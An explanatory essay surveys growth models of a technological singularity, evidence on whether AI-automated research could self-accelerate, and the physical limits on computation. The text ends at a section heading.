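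He did not take the infinity literally. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, which had so far required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He still thought the community would very likely grow at least 100-fold within the eleven years.

His equation supports that claim only weakly. With R = 0.1, C is 1.9 after five years, 3.8 after eight and about 12 after ten. It passes 100 only in the last six weeks before the equation's end date, when price-performance would have to be about 8,700 times its starting value. If the equation fails a year before that date, the gain is about 12-fold.

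### People and computers working together

The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed a simpler model, in which people keep contributing, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of computers, with V = e^W, so every addition to knowledge multiplies speed. For example, if a better sorting method halves the number of steps in a computation and a better circuit doubles the number of steps per second, together they make the computer four times as fast.

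If a constant number of people add to W at a steady rate, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the work at a rate proportional to their speed, then dV/dt = V², the hyperbola of the halving argument. Moravec considered a mixture most realistic:

dV/dt = V + V²

The first term comes from people and the second from computers. While V is small, the V² term is negligible and growth looks exponential. Later the V² term dominates, and V becomes infinite at a finite date.

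This comes with little warning. Suppose speed doubles every two years while people do nearly all the work. Nine years before the end date, speed is only about 5% above the old exponential. Two years before it, computers contribute as much as people do, and speed is twice what the exponential would give. Measurements scatter by more than a factor of two, so a chart of computer speeds might not show the loop until the last year or two.

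*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) replaces the gradual transition with a sudden one. AI's capability, A, grows exponentially until it equals that of its human engineers. From then on AI does the engineering itself, and dA/dt = kA². If the engineers start out 100 times as capable as the AI and its capability doubles every 18 months, AI matches them after 10 years and its capability becomes infinite 2.2 years later. With the same figures, capability in Moravec's mixture becomes infinite sooner, after about 10 years, because computers help before they match people.

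Kendiukhov offered these numbers only as an illustration, and they rest on comparing processors with brains by raw speed. He also argued that past growth alone can't determine r for a world in which the engineers improve. As long as engineers' ability is constant, growth is exponential whatever the relation between their ability and the rate of progress, and a suitable k can make any such relation match the data.

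Moravec thought V = e^W was "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He tried weaker assumptions and was surprised by how many still gave an infinity:

| Who adds to knowledge | Speed as a function of knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People only | V = e^W | exponential |
| Computers only | V = e^W | finite-time singularity |
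| People and computers | V = e^W | nearly exponential, then finite-time singularity |
| People and computers | V = W² | finite-time singularity |
| People and computers | V = W | exponential |

V = W² might hold if both the power of each computer and the number of computers grew in proportion to knowledge. In 1999 Moravec could not work out what happened between V = W and V = W². The answer is in Moravec (2003), *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*: any exponent above 1 gives a finite date, but the date recedes as the exponent gets closer to 1. For a quantity that starts with a doubling time of two years, it depends on r as follows:

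| Returns exponent, r | Years to infinity |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 |
| 1.5 | 5.8 |
| 1.1 | 29 |
| 1.01 | 289 |

A forecaster therefore needs to know how far r is above 1. At r = 1.01, the infinity is so far off that growth over the next few decades is almost exponential.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

Sandberg sets out the equations behind Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). In these equations, technology develops at a speed proportional to the world's knowledge, W, and knowledge grows in proportion to that speed. This gives W′ = gW, so knowledge grows exponentially at a constant rate g.

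Kurzweil then added resources for computation, which grow exponentially by themselves. If they start at 1 and grow at a rate c, the equation becomes

W′ = g e^(ct) W

Dividing by W shows that the growth rate of knowledge is now g e^(ct), which rises exponentially. Adding up the growth over time gives

log W = log W₀ + (g/c)(e^(ct) − 1)

where W₀ is the starting value. The logarithm of W grows exponentially, so W itself is a double exponential. With g at 10% a year and resources that double every ten years, knowledge grows at 20% a year after ten years and 40% after twenty. It is then 76 times its starting value, compared with 7.4 times if resources had stayed constant.

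Sandberg questions the assumption that resources grow on a fixed schedule. The economy and population that supply them presumably benefit from knowledge too, and he argues that any positive feedback from knowledge to resources would again make knowledge infinite at a finite date. If resources rise by only 7% whenever knowledge (W) doubles, they are proportional to W^0.1, so W′ = gW^1.1. With g at 10% a year, knowledge becomes infinite after 100 years.

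The objection is stronger because Kurzweil describes this feedback in his verbal account. He says that as a technology becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more resources for its development. His equations omit this link, so resources grow at the same rate regardless of how knowledge changes.

Not all feedback produces hyperbolic growth, though. If resources grow with the logarithm of knowledge, then W′ = gW log W, which again gives a double exponential. Kurzweil defended this form in a later discussion with Moravec and Vinge, using the example of the internet. When the number of users doubles, he said, the internet serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only logarithmically. The value of a network of n people is then n log n, rather than the n² of Metcalfe's law. Ord finds a similar form plausible for AI research, if each researcher benefits slightly from the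 work of all the others.

Kurzweil's other reason, that a finite world can't yield infinite knowledge, is less convincing. It also counts against the double exponential, which eventually exceeds every finite limit.

### Population as the missing link

The economist Michael Kremer published a model in 1993 in which people take the place of computers in the loop. Sandberg gives its equations. Output depends on technology, A, and population, L:

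Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α)

Y₀ is a constant, and α, between 0 and 1, reflects the difficulty of feeding more people from the same land. Output per person stays at subsistence level, because any surplus goes into supporting a larger population. Technology grows in proportion to the number of people who might have ideas and to the technology they can build on:

A′ = BLA

Because output per person is fixed, L must be proportional to A^((1−α)/α). If α = ½, for example, doubling technology doubles the population that the land can support. The growth rate of population is therefore (1−α)/α times that of technology, which is BL. This gives

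L′ = [B(1−α)/α]L²

Population then grows hyperbolically with r = 2, the exponent that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had fitted in 1960 without an economic model. Kremer compared the model with estimates for the last million years and found population growth roughly proportional to population.

The fit ended when higher output stopped leading to more births. Sandberg cites the theorist Francis Heylighen, who interprets this as a shift from having many children to having fewer and investing more in each. Technology kept advancing, but its advances no longer increased the population as quickly as before. A feedback loop can therefore stop producing hyperbolic growth when just one of its links weakens.

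Other links can replace population in the feedback loop. In an extension Sandberg describes, output pays for research equipment, and the rate at which technology grows depends on equipment and existing knowledge, each raised to a power. If the two powers add up to more than 1, for example 0.4 and 0.7, the model reaches a finite-time singularity even with a constant population. AI could restore the missing link more directly, since a company can copy a trained program onto new machines without the delay of raising more people.

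### When ideas get harder to find

Computer scientists objected early to models like Moravec's. In a mailing-list exchange preserved in Hanson (1999), *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney argued that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to total computing power. He expected diminishing returns, as well as losses from coordinating more and more computers and people.

The economist Charles Jones had already put both effects into a growth model in 1995. As Ord restates it, the equation is

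A′ = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ a measure of their productivity. The exponent λ, at most 1, sets the penalty for parallel research, which arises because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. With λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%. The exponent β, above zero, describes how much harder new ideas are to find once researchers have found the easy ones.

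With a constant number of researchers, r is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. Exponential progress then requires the number of researchers to grow. If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, technology doubles once for every two doublings in the number of researchers. Progress can therefore follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart despite steeply diminishing returns, as long as companies keep adding researchers.

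The outcome can change if AI replaces the researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research labour it gets from a given amount of computing, and let C be the computing power devoted to research. The total labour is then L = CA. If programmers double the software's efficiency, they can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

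A′ = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C constant, this becomes the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Better software increases the research force, which adds λ to the exponent, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas subtracts β. If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, r is 1.3 and growth is hyperbolic. If the values are reversed, r is 0.7 and growth is slower than exponential. If λ and β are equal, growth is exactly exponential. The halving argument is the extreme case, with λ = 1 and β = 0.

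This λ is unrelated to the shape parameter λ of the curve fits, where r = 1 − λ and a negative value meant acceleration. Here λ is positive, and a larger value makes acceleration more likely.

The values for human research may not carry over to AI. In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff suggested that a machine n times as large would do much more than n times as much science, because its parts could exchange ideas far faster than people can by talking. That would mean a λ above 1, which Jones's model excludes. But many copies of one program might all try the same ideas, which would make λ low.

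Growth can be fast even when r is below 1, because C can grow. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, for example, r is 0.7. If the computing power for research doubles every year, the software's efficiency settles into exponential growth, with five doublings every three years, or one about every seven months.

Ord points out that the model describes an explosion in efficiency, or in labour, rather than in intelligence, because its AI researchers become more numerous but never cleverer. He treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, but nobody has yet modelled this satisfactorily.

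### The time each loop takes

All these equations assume that each improvement affects the next one instantly. Real loops take time, because an AI system has to design a successor, and someone has to train it or build the chips, before it can start work. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time. It can keep growth from reaching infinity in a finite time, however strong the feedback is.

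He replaces the differential equation with a rule for going from one generation to the next:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Here f(Aₙ) is the gain that generation n makes possible. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the continuous version, dA/dt = A², becomes infinite after exactly one year when a generation takes one year. With yearly generations, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is superexponential, and the average doubling time falls to 34 days in the fifth year. But A is finite at every date, because only a finite number of generations come before that date and each adds a finite amount.

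The same holds whenever the generation time has a lower bound, however small. It also holds in a smoother model, in which current progress depends on the value of A a fixed time earlier. In a model with generations, a finite-time singularity therefore requires the generation time itself to shrink towards zero fast enough, and a doubling time that shrinks towards zero is not sufficient.

Ord's theorem states exactly what a finite-time singularity requires when the generation time can vary:

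- **The Zeno condition:** the generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. The name refers to Zeno's paradox, in which a runner must cover infinitely many ever-shorter distances.
- **The boundlessness condition:** the gains in A add up to infinity.

The halving argument meets both conditions, since its generation times add up to four years and speed doubles with each generation. A loop in which each generation takes half as long as the last and adds just 1 to A also meets them, so the gains don't have to grow from one generation to the next.

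A loop fails the Zeno condition if its generations take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit, so no finite period contains infinitely many generations. About 12,000 fit into the first ten years. A loop fails the boundlessness condition if its gains halve along with its generation times, as in ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, because A then never gains more than 1 in total. Ord suspects that something similar would happen to an AI agent that repeatedly rewrote only its scaffold, the software around a fixed model. The rounds might take seconds, but the improvements would soon run out.

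Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two loops. In the first, the generation time falls as 1/n and each generation multiplies A by 2^A, but there is no finite-time singularity. The second does have a finite-time singularity, even though its generation time falls only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and generation n adds only 1/n to A.

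A loop with a singularity can grow far more slowly for decades than a loop without one. If both loops start at A = 1 and their first generation takes a year, A in the loop without a singularity has more than 600 digits after four generations, which take 25 months. In the loop with a singularity, A becomes infinite after about 100 years, but a year before that it is still only about 460.

Sandberg describes a model of city growth with a similar requirement. Larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per person, so r is above 1, but each burst of growth exhausts some resource. A new innovation must then lift the limit, and it must come sooner in larger cities. With an exponent of 1.2, a city ten times as large has only 63% as much time between innovations. Growth stays superexponential only as long as people keep innovating at this increasing pace.

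### Four phases of an explosion

The theorem doesn't determine how short generations can become. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that they could approach zero. Some loops in AI research take decades, such as developing a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Improving a model's main training run takes months. The loops that take seconds affect only a small part of the process. AI might shorten any of these loops substantially, but each probably has a minimum length.

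If the generation time falls to a minimum and each generation still improves A by the same percentage, growth ends up exponential again, at a higher rate. Ord describes the whole course in four phases:

- **Phase 0:** People do the research, and A grows exponentially at human speed.
- **Phase 1:** AI takes over more of the work and generations get shorter. The growth rate rises, so growth is superexponential.
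- **Phase 2:** The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
- **Phase 3:** A approaches a ceiling, and the curve turns out to be an S-curve.

In a hypothetical example, each generation improves A by 50% and takes a year under human research. AI then makes each generation 10% shorter than the last, down to a minimum of one month. Without the minimum, infinitely many generations would fit into ten years, and A would become infinite. With the minimum, phase 1 lasts a little over nine years and multiplies A by about 17,000. In phase 2, A grows 130-fold a year. Ten years after the start, A has grown about 650,000-fold, compared with 58-fold at the human pace.

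A hyperbola would fit this record well for most of phase 1, but its end date would be wrong. Nor could the two numbers that matter most, the minimum generation time and the height of the ceiling, be read from the fit. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a finite-time singularity, because whether one occurs depends on the whole future course of the loop. A measured r above 1 is some evidence for a singularity, but r can change as A grows. He suggests requiring AI companies to report how long their generations take, especially the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

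He argues against a finite-time singularity by proving that a minimum generation time prevents an infinity. His argument also assumes that such a minimum exists, which is an engineering judgement, but a safe one, since no physical process takes zero time. It is still unknown how low the minimum is, and this matters far more in practice than whether one exists. With a minimum of one day instead of one month, phase 2 in the example would multiply A by 1.5 every day.

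Growth doesn't need to be superexponential to be disruptive. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times as fast but doesn't otherwise change the shape of the growth curve. An exponential curve would stay exponential, with a doubling time a tenth as long. Society would have one year to adjust to what would otherwise have been a decade of progress.

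## Testing whether the feedback is strong enough

A feedback loop produces hyperbolic growth only if its returns exponent is above 1. The equations don't determine this exponent, so researchers estimate it from history by comparing how fast a technology improved with how much research the improvement took. They have more than forty years of data for computer chips but little more than a decade for AI software, and the software figures are much less reliable.

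### Eighteen times the research for the same doubling

The best-known estimate concerns Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. Conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung also do other research, so they used patents to estimate how much of these companies' research budgets went into chips. They then divided the total by the average income of university graduates to get the number of researchers the money could have hired, although some of it paid for equipment.

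The number of researchers working to increase transistor density rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while density kept doubling about every two years (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). If each researcher had stayed as productive as in 1971, density would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014. Instead, research productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a year.

Other ways of counting give an 8-fold to 26-fold rise in research. For Intel alone the rise is 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Leaving out much of the early research would make the rise look too steep, so Bloom and colleagues took care to include firms that have since declined, such as Fairchild.

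Density doubled 21.5 times in 43 years while research effort doubled 4.2 times, or about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. In Jones's equation, growth is steady only if λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of the technology. If parallel research carries no penalty (λ = 1), β is therefore about 0.19, and the returns exponent r for a constant number of researchers is 1 − β, or 0.81. By this equation, if the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to almost eight by 2014.

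This is evidence against self-sustaining acceleration by human researchers, meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Research productivity also fell outside the chip industry, by about 5% a year for crop yields and for the American economy as a whole.

The same figures give a very different result if AI does the research, because better chips can then run more researchers for the same money. If research labour grows in proportion to chip density, r is 1 + λ − β, or 1.81. Even the count for Intel alone gives 1.6.

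That overstates the strength of the hardware loop, because part of the research money buys equipment, which nobody can copy like a program. Each round of hardware improvement also takes years, while a company can put better AI software to work almost immediately.

### Returns to software research

Studies of AI usually report the return to research, the number of doublings in efficiency that one doubling of research effort produces in the long run. In Jones's equation it equals λ/β, and for chips it was about 5. When AI supplies all the labour, the return to research is above 1 exactly when the returns exponent is above 1. Many papers call both numbers r, so they are easy to confuse.

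In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) rely on a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of the return range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the return stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about 1.5 years.

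Progress would speed up much faster at the top of that range than at the bottom. Suppose efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over, with λ = 1 and constant computing power. At a return of 1.9, progress becomes ten times as fast after 1.7 years, during which efficiency improves about 130-fold. At a return of 1.2, the same speedup takes 4.9 years and requires a millionfold improvement in efficiency, which may not be possible.

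The estimates are weak. Researchers don't observe the efficiency of AI algorithms directly, but infer it from the progress that growth in computing power does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of recent efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. Research effort is also hard to measure. Companies publish staff numbers but not how many of their staff do research, and outsiders don't know how much the companies spend on running AI for research.

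There is more agreement about research done by humans alone. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of software, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), find no self-sustaining acceleration unless AI adds a feedback loop. The same is true of chips, crops and medicine.

### The dispute over computing for experiments

AI researchers need computing power both to run and to test their ideas. A company with a million AI researchers but no more chips than before might have a million ideas waiting to be tested.

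How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, which is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, one input can largely replace the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output.

The table gives total research effort in a simple case where labour grows and experimental computing stays constant. The two start out equally important, and total effort starts at 1.

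| Elasticity of substitution | 10% more labour | 10 times the labour | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |
| 1 | 1.05 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many AI researchers could only double research effort. Effort would then stop growing, and the loop's exponent would fall back to its value for a constant workforce, which is below 1. But a 10% increase in labour produces almost exactly the same research effort at elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 2. Data from years when the balance between labour and computing changed little therefore can't show what would happen if labour grew 100-fold.

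Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative price of researchers and computing. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it remains possible if small experiments are enough.

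There is evidence for both. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, and better methods might extend this further. But algorithmic progress in the main phase of training seems to have been faster at the largest scale (about 2.5-fold a year) than at small scale (1.5-fold). Some improvements may therefore be useless until a company has enough computing power to exploit them.

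Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for that difference. Companies expected to have more computing power each year, so they looked for algorithms that work well at large scale. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for other algorithms and found them. This is plausible but has no direct evidence, and past data can't provide any because computing power never stopped growing.

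A company could help test whether the feedback is strong enough by randomly giving some teams more AI labour and others more computing power, then comparing their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Better AI could also increase computing power by earning money that pays for more chips. Tom Davidson and three co-authors modelled this in 2026 and found that feedback through revenue can add to feedback through software, so the two together may be strong enough even if neither is on its own. They also found that AI could in principle set off an explosion even if some tasks resist automation, provided it automates both hardware and software research fast enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks resist automation.

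### A threshold for today's AI

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the whole loop as it stands in 2026. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, and follow a small improvement round the loop:

1. Algorithms become 1% more efficient. This has the same effect as 1% more training compute, which raises the index by about 0.065 points.
2. The more capable AI increases research effort by some percentage per index point.
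3. The extra research effort makes algorithms more efficient. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about 1.

The loop sustains itself if the original 1% increase produces a further increase of at least 1%. This requires each index point to raise research effort by at least 15% or so, because 0.065 × 15 is roughly 1.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual figure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that a later model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

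The fourfold gain is very likely too high, since it comes from people's impressions of their own work. Technical workers in a separate survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would give only 4% per point. Labour is also only part of research effort, so making people faster increases total effort by less.

The threshold, however, is no more certain than the estimate. It changes a great deal with the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, if research effort triples every year in each case:

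| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (main training phase, small scale) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5× (main training phase, largest scale) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3× (the figure Cunningham and colleagues use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5× (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10× (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

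With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. The other four leave the loop too weak.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably rising, because early language models contributed almost nothing to research and recent ones contribute a lot.

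Their paper also makes a second test possible, based on budgets. If a company spends its research money efficiently, the share it spends on running AI shows how strongly research depends on AI labour. Older estimates suggest that one index point is worth about 15–30% more AI researchers. On those estimates, running AI would have to take up at least half of the research budget to reach the 15% threshold. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still small compared with the shares for staff and experiments.

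It is growing very fast, though. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which daily spending on coding agents for the median researcher rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

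Two of the paper's nine authors wrote a note on it for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. They call the calculation "very loose" and say that a substantial acceleration can't be ruled out. That seems a fair reading. Chan and colleagues also write that AI has not yet reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. They cite the same calculation, so their claim is not independent confirmation.

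### What AI companies report

The most striking figures come from Anthropic, where AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that Claude "leads", with only high-level human supervision, rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but rating errors are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

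Yet Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two findings are compatible because AI can do nearly all of one activity without doubling the overall pace. If writing code took a third of a researcher's time and AI did it instantly, the researcher would work only 1.5 times as fast, because the other two-thirds would take as long as before.

A similar limit applies to the algorithms that AI improves. If two necessary steps of training each use half the computing power and AI makes one of them use almost none, overall efficiency only about doubles. Some components also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, with rapid progress until the components that are easy to improve run out.

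Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit and leave the rest to people. METR has since tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and each 1% gain had taken about 16 hours of work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimised version. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. This is a hard test, since people had already found most of the easy improvements, but an AI that has to sustain its own improvement will always face algorithms that earlier AI has improved.

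Agents do better at some tasks that require judgement. When Anthropic compared AI with human researchers at choosing the next step in a project, its Claude Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

### Walsh's and Thorstad's objections

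The computer scientist Toby Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but without a runaway increase in their intelligence. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gives six arguments against exponential growth in intelligence. These arguments would count even more against hyperbolic growth.

One objection is that speed isn't intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still can't play chess. This is right, and it limits what we can conclude from models of computing speed, because running an AI researcher faster or in more copies speeds up research only if the AI can do the research. But the objection is weaker for systems that already complete research tasks that take experts hours or days.

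Another argument, which Walsh considered one of the strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, he wrote, but better speech recognition had not improved deep learning. A decade later, AI systems write and test code for training their successors, so his example no longer holds. His distinction still matters, because agents may improve whatever is easy to measure, such as the speed of a training program, without finding ways to make AI more capable in general. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

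He argues from diminishing returns that if each generation improves by half as much as the one before, intelligence never more than doubles. Such a loop fails Ord's boundlessness condition, but a loop whose gains shrink more slowly can meet it. The estimates of the return to research are attempts to measure how fast returns diminish, and they already account for new ideas becoming harder to find.

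The other three are less specific:

- Human intelligence may not be a special point at which runaway growth begins. But the feedback models need only some level of ability at AI research, whether or not it coincides with the human level.
- Intelligence may have limits. Walsh concedes that nobody knows whether these are near the human level or far above it.
- Some problems become exponentially harder as they get larger. If a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, doubling a computer's speed only increases the manageable size by one. This rules out perfect solutions to many problems, but people do AI research without perfect solutions, and so could AI.

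Walsh also points out that "exponential growth in intelligence" means little without a scale, because the same growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how efficiency affects the score and how the score affects research, then multiplying the two. Doubling every score would double the first number and halve the second, leaving the product unchanged.

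The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects to the growth assumptions themselves. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), cites him for the point that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. It adds that growth in finite systems usually slows long before any singularity.

This objection is strong against an infinite rise but weaker against a large one. In the comments on Princeton CITP's post, Paul Christiano accepted that growth must eventually slow, but asked whether the whole economy might first grow by 10% or 100% a year.

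The lower the return to research, the longer the growth has to last. At a return of 1.9, the loop has to hold over a 130-fold improvement in efficiency to produce a tenfold speed-up. Larger improvements have happened before, as the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. At a return of 1.2, the same speed-up would require the loop to hold over a millionfold improvement, and Thorstad's doubt seems well justified.

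Ord points out that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a finite-time singularity, which weakens the case on both sides. But measured returns can still show whether progress is likely to speed up over the next few years.

### Observations that would count for each side

Faster progress alone would be poor evidence of a self-sustaining loop, because companies are also adding staff and chips, and either can speed up progress without strengthening the feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also describes how feedback can become strong enough to amplify itself before progress visibly accelerates, so a steady trend doesn't rule out such a loop.

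The clearest sign of strong feedback would be algorithmic progress that speeds up while the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay the same. Companies rarely hold either constant, so analysts would have to estimate how much the extra staff and chips contributed. A randomised trial would also provide strong evidence if teams with a newer model made at least 15% more research progress per index point, assuming the usual estimate of the threshold is right. Large improvements by AI agents to model designs, which are slow and expensive to test, would be strong evidence too.

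If AI leads a growing share of research but algorithmic efficiency improves no faster, that would be evidence that the feedback loop is weak. The evidence would be stronger if the remaining delays came from experiments and training runs, which can take three months or longer, because extra AI researchers would do little to shorten them. A strong preference among managers for doubling their computing power over doubling their researchers would also suggest a weak loop.

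Most of this information exists only inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish three things in particular: how fast their algorithms improve, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide research spending among people, experiments, data and running AI. Companies more readily publish the share of code that AI writes, but that figure doesn't measure any of the three.

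## Physical limits on computation

Computing cannot grow without limit, whatever curve it follows and however strong the feedback between AI and research becomes. Computers contain finite energy, take up space and give off heat, and physicists have calculated how much computing is possible within these constraints. Estimates of the limits range from about 200 times today's efficiency for silicon chips to about 10³⁴ times today's speed for a machine that nobody could build.

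### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information turns at least this much energy into heat:

kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and ln 2 is 0.693. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule can therefore power at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

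The physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* why erasing a bit requires a minimum amount of energy. The laws of physics never turn two different microscopic states into the same one. But erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so the information about its old value has to go somewhere. If it doesn't go into another bit, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Operations that lose no information have no such minimum. NOT, for example, swaps 0 and 1, so the output reveals the input. AND does lose information, because an output of 0 can come from three different pairs of inputs. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that an experiment confirmed Landauer's principle in 2012.

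Cooling a computer doesn't reduce the total energy needed for erasure. An erasure at 3 kelvins takes a hundredth as much energy as one at room temperature, but a refrigerator must pump the heat back up to room temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work for each joule it removes, which cancels the saving exactly. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) raises this objection to devices that run at 0.015 kelvins, where removing a joule takes about 20,000 joules of work.

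*Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) points out that a device reaches Landauer's minimum energy use only if it stays in equilibrium throughout the computation, which would take infinitely long. Any computation that finishes in a finite time therefore uses more energy than this minimum, and faster computations use even more.

### Limits on speed and memory

Landauer's limit concerns energy that turns into heat. Speed is limited by a different quantity, the energy a computer contains, even if it could reuse all of it. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system needs at least

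t = h/4E

to change into a clearly distinguishable state. E is its average energy above the lowest possible level, and h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A system that flips back and forth between two states can therefore make 4E/h changes per second. A computer has to run through a long sequence of different states, for which the maximum is half as high, or about 3 × 10³³ operations per second for each joule. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each one then runs more slowly.

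Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. His formula limits a mass m to processing mc²/h bits per second, where c is the speed of light, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for one kilogram. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty relation between energy and time. His number still has the right order of magnitude, since the maximum Margolus and Levitin proved is only two to four times as high.

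Memory has a limit too. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein showed that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is h divided by 2π. For one kilogram and one metre, Sandberg gives a limit of around 10⁴³ bits. Doubling the radius or the energy doubles the limit, but no finite machine can have infinite memory. Black holes reach this limit exactly. One with a mass of a kilogram would be far smaller than an atomic nucleus and would hold about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, or 4,800 terabytes.

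### The one-kilogram laptop

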